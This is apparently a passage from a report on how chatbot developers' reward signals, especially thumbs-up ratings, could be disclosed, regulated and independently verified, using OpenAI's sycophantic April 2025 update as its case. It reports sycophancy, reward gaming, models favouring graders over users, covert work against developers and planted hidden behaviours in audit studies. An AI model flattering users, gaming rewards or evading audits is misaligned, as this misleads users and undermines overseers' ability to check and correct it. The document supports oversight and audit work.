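Illinois's SB 315 imposes similar requirements and adds annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor might examine a reward based on thumbs ratings if the developer's framework treated manipulation as a serious risk, but developers have considerable freedom over what their frameworks include. Georgetown Law notes that OpenAI removed mass manipulation from its pre-release risk framework on 15 April 2025, ten days before it finished rolling out the sycophantic update.

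### Proposals to restrict engagement

Some legislators have tried to regulate what chatbots optimise for, not just what developers disclose about it. An early version of California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from encouraging more use or rewarding users at unpredictable intervals. Legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill. The final law instead requires companies, among other things, to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to have a protocol for conversations about suicide.

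A second California bill from 2025, AB 1064, dealt with sycophancy more directly. It would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably put validating the child's beliefs ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety. It also covered chatbots that put engagement ahead of safety measures. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025, saying its broad restrictions could end up banning minors from using these tools altogether.

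AB 1064 didn't require companies to publish their reward signals. But a company defending its product under such a law would have needed evidence about whether its training favoured validation over accuracy, and an obvious first step would have been to measure the difference in reward between the two.

A rule that covered only engagement would be easier to avoid. A thumbs reward measures approval of a response, not time spent or return visits, so a company that trains on thumbs ratings could truthfully say it doesn't train for engagement, even if the resulting flattery makes people come back more often. The withdrawn GPT-4o update did well with test users on both approval and return visits, so a law that covers only one could miss the cause of the problem.

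### Orders, letters and lawsuits

Authorities and courts can also demand information that no disclosure law requires a company to publish. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and xAI, to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how they make money from user engagement, how they process users' messages and generate responses, and how they test for harm before and after release.

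A company's full answer about how it generates responses could include its feedback reward, but the FTC's public announcement of its orders didn't list reward weights among the information requested. The agency published its questions, but the companies' answers are largely confidential. The FTC normally uses such orders to write a general study, which can take years. Similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 led to a staff report in September 2024.

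In December 2025 attorneys general from dozens of US states and territories wrote to 13 AI companies about what they called "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked the companies to test for such outputs before release, notify users who had seen harmful ones and let independent auditors publish their findings without the company's approval. Such an audit could measure how sycophantic a model is, but the auditor would need access to the training records to determine how much a reward contributed to the sycophancy.

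The letter became public immediately, but the companies could decline its request. The New York attorney general's subpoena to OpenAI is compulsory. It covers sycophancy, so it could require OpenAI to hand over the reward weights and test results from April 2025, depending on its exact wording and on whether any objections from OpenAI succeed.

Lawsuits can also force disclosure through *discovery*, the stage in which each side must hand over relevant documents. The people and states suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's behaviour can request training records and internal messages, and question employees under oath. What they obtain often stays confidential under a court order unless it appears in a public filing or at trial. In a copyright case brought by The New York Times and others, for example, a judge ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to produce 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations, which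 the plaintiffs' lawyers could study but the public couldn't.

So far, the lawsuits have made public more allegations than training records. The Brooks and Florida complaints relied on public material about sycophancy, which is normal because plaintiffs usually write complaints before discovery begins. Later filings could contain much better evidence.

Georgetown Law suggests that investigators ask OpenAI who approved the April 2025 update, how it performed on the company's safety tests, and which model parameters and training data the company changed after the rollback. OpenAI could answer these questions without giving the weight of the thumbs reward, so an investigator interested in the reward should also request the reward weights, saved reward scores, any ablation results, and the written findings of the OpenAI teams that investigated the update.

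### What social media platforms must explain

The EU has a rule that could serve as a model for public disclosure of rewards. Article 27 of the Digital Services Act applies to recommender systems, the software that decides which posts or videos a platform shows each user. A platform must explain the main parameters in its terms and conditions, in plain language. It must identify the most important criteria, give the reasons for their relative importance, and describe any options users have to change the parameters.

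A platform can comply with the rule by explaining, for example, that it ranks posts mainly by how likely a user is to reply, because it considers replies a sign of interest. X chose to publish its numerical weights, but the rule doesn't require this. It also doesn't require platforms to show how the criteria affect users.

Article 27 covers online platforms that recommend information to their users, so it doesn't naturally apply to how a developer trains a chatbot to write. But a similar rule for chatbots would be easy to draft. It would require the developer to list the main things it rewards in training, say which count most and why, and tell users whether they can keep their own ratings out of training.

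If such a rule had applied in April 2025, OpenAI would have had to tell users that it was now rewarding responses for predicted thumbs-ups, if it considered that reward one of the main ones. It would also have had to explain what its primary reward was and why that reward mattered more. Users still wouldn't have known whether the thumbs-up reward favoured flattery, because OpenAI would have described its priorities without measuring their effect.

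## Checking that a disclosure is true

Suppose a developer publishes its reward components, their weights and how much each one adds to sycophancy. Outsiders can test some of these statements just by using the chatbot, but most require access that only the developer can give.

| Access | Check | A false statement it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| The public model | Count how often successive versions agree with false beliefs | "The new version is less sycophantic" |
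| The public model and the model from before reinforcement learning | Compare the total change in agreement with the published contributions | "These are all the components" |
| The reward model | Score matched pairs of agreeing and correcting responses | "Our thumbs reward doesn't favour agreement" |
| The ratings | Look for what well-rated responses have in common | "Our users reward accuracy above all" |
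| Training records | Recalculate the rewards from the logs | "The thumbs reward had a weight of 0.1" |
| Training records and computing power | Repeat the training without the thumbs reward | "The thumbs reward made little difference" |

### Testing the public model

The easiest check is to write prompts that contain false beliefs and count how often each version of the model agrees with them. Suppose a developer with the rewards in the worked example says that it removed the thumbs reward and that agreement fell from 25.0% to 13.6%. A tester would need about 185 prompts per version for an 80% chance of detecting a fall that large at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall from 16.1% to 13.6% would take about 3,200 prompts per version. Outside researchers can run either test because they need only the model's responses, not users' clicks.

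Testing for a reward's side effects can also help. If a developer says it has dropped a reward like Meta's heart reward, but the model is as cheerful as before and still asks few follow-up questions, there is some reason to doubt the claim.

Timing is a bigger obstacle than cost. OpenAI began withdrawing the April 2025 update within days, so a researcher who wants to compare versions has to save responses from every release before knowing which releases will matter. The researcher also needs to test the chatbot itself, not only the version sold to programmers, which may not use the same system prompt.

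These tests can refute a statement about behaviour, such as OpenAI's claim that the restored GPT-4o was more balanced. They are much weaker evidence about training. If a company says it stopped using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward, but the model is as sycophantic as before, the company may have lied, or the sycophancy may have come from fine-tuning instead.

### Why behaviour doesn't identify the reward

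In the simplified calculation, an outsider who knew a response's probability before and after training could work back to its reward:

β × reward = ln(new probability / old probability) + ln Z

Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when comparing two responses, leaving β times the difference in their total rewards. The same product can come from strong training on a small difference or weak training on a large one, and the same total can come from different combinations of component rewards. In the worked example, agreement falls from 30% to 25.0% when the thumbs reward has a weight of 0.5. It would fall by the same amount with no thumbs reward and a single other reward whose gap is −0.25.

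If the developer hasn't released the model from before reinforcement learning, outsiders know even less. They can't tell whether the rewards moved the model's rate of agreement to 25%, or whether it already agreed 25% of the time after fine-tuning and then learned from rewards that favoured neither side.

With access to that earlier model, outsiders can check whether the contributions a developer publishes for its components add up to the measured change in the log-odds of agreement. In the example, the contributions are +0.75 for the thumbs reward and −1.0 for the primary reward, so the log-odds should fall by 0.25. If outsiders find that the model agrees 41.4% of the time, the log-odds have risen by 0.5, which leaves 0.75 unexplained. The developer may have left out a component or misreported one. Real training also often departs from the formula, so a mismatch justifies questions but doesn't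 prove that the disclosure is false.

#### Attempts to infer a reward

*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tried this on two very small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They first trained the models to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then paired non-toxic responses from the trained model with toxic ones from the model before this training, and fitted a new reward that scored the non-toxic responses higher.

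The inferred rewards identified toxic text with about 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one, though the paper's abstract gives a maximum of 85%. The larger model's inferred reward did slightly better than the classifier used to train that model. This is impressive for toxicity detection, but it also means the inferred reward differed from the real one.

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, deal with this ambiguity by estimating a range of rewards that fit the behaviour and narrowing it as they add data. An auditor can use the width of the range to judge how far to trust the result. The researchers also tested the inferred reward by using it to train the original model again. Toxicity fell about as much as it had with the real reward. When they used a reward inferred from only the first fifth of the data, the model learned to avoid toxic words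 by writing repetitive or broken text.

Inferring the reward worked less well for helpfulness, which is closer to what a chatbot's users rate. The inferred reward ranked the trained model's response above the untrained model's about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The result was almost the same for models with one billion and eight billion parameters, so larger models may not make the task much easier.

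Both teams needed responses generated before reinforcement learning and were looking for a single reward for one quality. Even a perfect estimate of the total reward wouldn't show how much weight thumbs ratings had in it, so these methods can't yet verify a published weight.

### Testing the reward model and the ratings

An assessor with access to the reward model can measure the gap directly by submitting matched pairs of responses, one that agrees with the user and one that corrects them, much as OpenAI compared scores in its goblin audit. The assessor should keep the prompts secret until scoring is finished so that the developer can't prepare for them.

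The assessor also needs to know that the developer used this reward model in training. One way to check is to rescore responses from the training logs and see whether the results match the scores saved at the time.

Ratings are harder to inspect because nobody can read a million of them. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a method for summarising sets of paired comparisons without deciding in advance what to look for:

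1. A program turns each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one response's numbers from the other's.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, breaks these differences down into 32 recurring features, of which about four are active in a typical pair.
3. A language model describes each feature in words, such as "uses emojis".
4. A regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, holding length constant.

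On seven public datasets, these features captured about two-thirds of a conventional reward model's improvement over guessing. Where people had explained their choices, at least one active feature matched the explanation 60% of the time, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

In Chatbot Arena, the strongest preference was against refusals, which were associated with a drop of about 31 percentage points in a response's chance of winning. Voters often chose toxic answers over proper refusals. The researchers reversed the votes in up to 1,000 of these comparisons and trained a reward model on the changed data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and its performance on other tests stayed about the same. The regression used to identify these votes shows only correlations, but the experiment confirms that the votes affected what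 a reward model learned.

Some of the findings bear on flattery. People in the Community Alignment dataset preferred optimistic responses that left out criticism, while Reddit users tended to favour a critical stance. A company's statement that its users like honest criticism could therefore be true even if another company's users don't, and the method used by Movva and colleagues could test it. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes an earlier method that turns people's choices into written principles. Movva and colleagues report that their method found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences, and that the earlier one missed the preference for unsafe answers in Chatbot Arena.

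An assessor would have to adapt the method for thumbs data, because users rate one response at a time and there is no second response to subtract. The method also analyses responses without their prompts. Including the prompts didn't improve its predictions on these datasets, but whether a response agrees with a false belief depends on what the user said. The method might therefore detect that users like a validating tone, but not that they like being told they are right when they are wrong. The researchers also filtered out questions with objectively correct answers, where agreement with a mistake is easiest to recognise.

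#### Looking for what nobody disclosed

Checking published statements may not reveal a behaviour that the developer didn't mention or didn't know about. *AuditBench* (2026) presents a way to compare tools for finding such behaviours. The researchers trained 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours among them and had AI agents investigate the models. Giving the agents a new tool didn't always improve their investigations.

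The best choice of tool also depended on how a model had acquired its behaviour. Results for models trained on synthetic documents often did not hold for models trained on example conversations or with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, the algorithm that learns from single responses marked good or bad. Nobody knows which of these models most resembles a commercial chatbot. The planted behaviours were also narrow and deliberate, which may have made them easier to find than sycophancy that builds up gradually from many parts of training. An audit that finds no such behaviour is therefore only weak evidence that the model lacks it.

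### Checking the training records

An assessor inside the company can check a reward weight directly. The assessor first confirms that the records belong to the right model by comparing the last saved copy from the training run with the released model. The assessor then reads the configuration file, which should list the reward components, their weights and any penalties.

Logs are better evidence than the configuration file because someone may have changed a setting partway through. If the logs contain each component's score and the total reward, the assessor can work out the weights without relying on the developer's description. Suppose they show these two responses:

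| | Primary score | Thumbs score | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.95 |
| Response B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.85 |

The only weights that fit both rows are 1 for the primary reward and 0.5 for the thumbs reward, so a published thumbs weight of 0.1 would be false. With more responses, the assessor can check whether these weights give every total. If they don't, the developer may have left out a component or combined the scores in some other way.

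To measure how the thumbs reward changed the model, the assessor still has to run an ablation or ask the developer to run one. At least one repeat of the training should keep the reward, because two runs of the same recipe never produce exactly the same model. If agreement varies by three percentage points between runs that both keep the reward, a two-point fall after removing it is little evidence that the reward increased agreement.

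### OpenAI's embedded assessments

OpenAI has begun to let some outsiders work with its internal records. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announces pilots with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it is assessing | Access that could help to check a reward |
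|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer's intentions, and whether training encouraged this | Saved copies of models, relevant training data, and records of interventions in training |
| Goodfire | Training runs, in order to monitor and debug them | Models' internal activity |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Saved copies from that run, and responses the model wrote during it |
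| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception and manipulation | Transcripts from training and evaluation runs |

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement that assessors receive what each evaluation needs, which can include source code, training data and discussions with the responsible researchers. This is the right kind of material for checking a reward, but none of the four has announced that it will look at user feedback.

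Apollo Research's assessment comes closest to checking this kind of disclosure. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI, studying, among other questions, whether training incentivises models to subvert control. Finding out whether training incentivised flattery would require similar evidence. In earlier work with OpenAI, Apollo found that as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what a grader prefers over what the user asked for. METR could learn about a reward based on thumbs ratings only if the training run it is examining used one.

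#### Who decides what gets published

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But Apollo can publicly explain how these limits affected its work.

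Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out similar terms for a six-week pilot starting in early December. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will report what it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. Transluce isn't accepting payment for the pilot.

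Companies have had this kind of control before. Those that participated in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* approved which non-public information METR could disclose. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors, published in September, include time to fix problems before publication.

Under terms like Apollo's, an assessor could probably confirm that a published weight was accurate, since the number would already be public. It would be harder for the assessor to report a second feedback reward that OpenAI had not disclosed. OpenAI could argue that the details were confidential, and readers might learn only that redactions had affected the conclusions.

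#### How much the assessors can see

Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say the pilots fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, noted that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before talking substantively with anyone the company hasn't approved in advance. Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

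OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Logs matter more than conversations for checking a published weight, but conversations can help an assessor learn which logs to ask for. An engineer's passing remark about a new use for the ratings could be the only clue.

### Proofs about training

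An assessor who reads training records months later has to trust that nobody has edited them. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) describes a way to detect edits. The developer computes a hash of each record, a short code that changes if the record changes. It combines the hashes in pairs and repeats this with the results until one hash is left, which it signs. If the developer publishes this final hash when it releases the model, it can't later substitute different records without being caught.

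This structure also lets people check one file without opening the rest. To prove that a reward configuration was among a million records, the developer would need to reveal only that file and about 20 hashes. By itself, this proves only that the file hasn't changed, so the developer could still have signed a false one.

To rule that out, someone has to show that the recorded procedure produces the released model. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) points out that repeating the whole training run would cost as much as the original, and that developers would probably be unwilling to reveal their data and settings. The 2020 method also assumes that repeating the training gives an identical result, but small variations in hardware normally prevent this for large models.

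*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes tests that tolerate such variations and require less computation. The developer saves copies of the model throughout training and gives them to a verifier, along with the data and code. The verifier repeats a few short stretches of the training and checks that each one ends close to the next saved copy. A model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on, so for the other stretches, the verifier checks for this improvement on the data that the developer listed. If there is none, the model probably trained on something else.

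In experiments with GPT-2 and the Pythia models, Choi and colleagues' tests caught a wide variety of attempts to cheat. The tests can add as little as 1.3% to the computation used in training. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the tests aren't provably secure, and that the verifier must be trustworthy enough to handle the data and the model.

Those experiments involved predicting text, and the tests would need changes for reinforcement learning. The model writes its own responses during that stage, so the developer would have to save them along with their scores. The test based on recent improvement might not work, because reinforcement learning makes low-scoring responses less likely instead of more likely. Repeating short stretches of training should still work in principle, and it could expose a false reward weight because the wrong weight would push the model in a different direction.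 But the formal guarantee Choi and colleagues aim for covers only the data. They note that earlier work defined, but did not solve, the harder problem of also proving the training settings, which would include reward weights.

### How a truthful disclosure can mislead

A developer could truthfully say that it has removed the reward based on users' thumbs ratings and still train its model to please users. Its primary reward model might have learned partly from users' choices between two responses, or the developer might have replaced the thumbs reward with one for return visits. An assessor who examines only the thumbs reward would not detect either.

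The developer could also use the ratings to choose training examples. Suppose a model agrees with false beliefs 30% of the time, and users give a thumbs-up to 60% of the agreeing responses and 30% of the correcting ones. If the developer keeps only the responses with a thumbs-up for fine-tuning, the share that agree is

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 46%

A model that learned to imitate these examples would agree with false beliefs about 46% of the time, even though its training used no user-feedback reward. In the worked example, a thumbs reward with a weight of 1 raised agreement only to 41.4%. A list of reward components would not reveal this, and neither would a proof of training data, because the developer could describe the examples accurately without saying how it chose them. To catch this, an assessor should start with the stored ratings and find every program that reads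 them.

A check can also go out of date. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than a month after updating ChatGPT's everyday models in August 2026. An assessor's report should identify the exact model it covers, ideally by hash, and readers shouldn't assume the findings apply to the next one. Even the annual audits Illinois will require from 2028 could miss a reward that a developer added and withdrew within a week, as OpenAI did in April 2025, unless the developer kept the logs.
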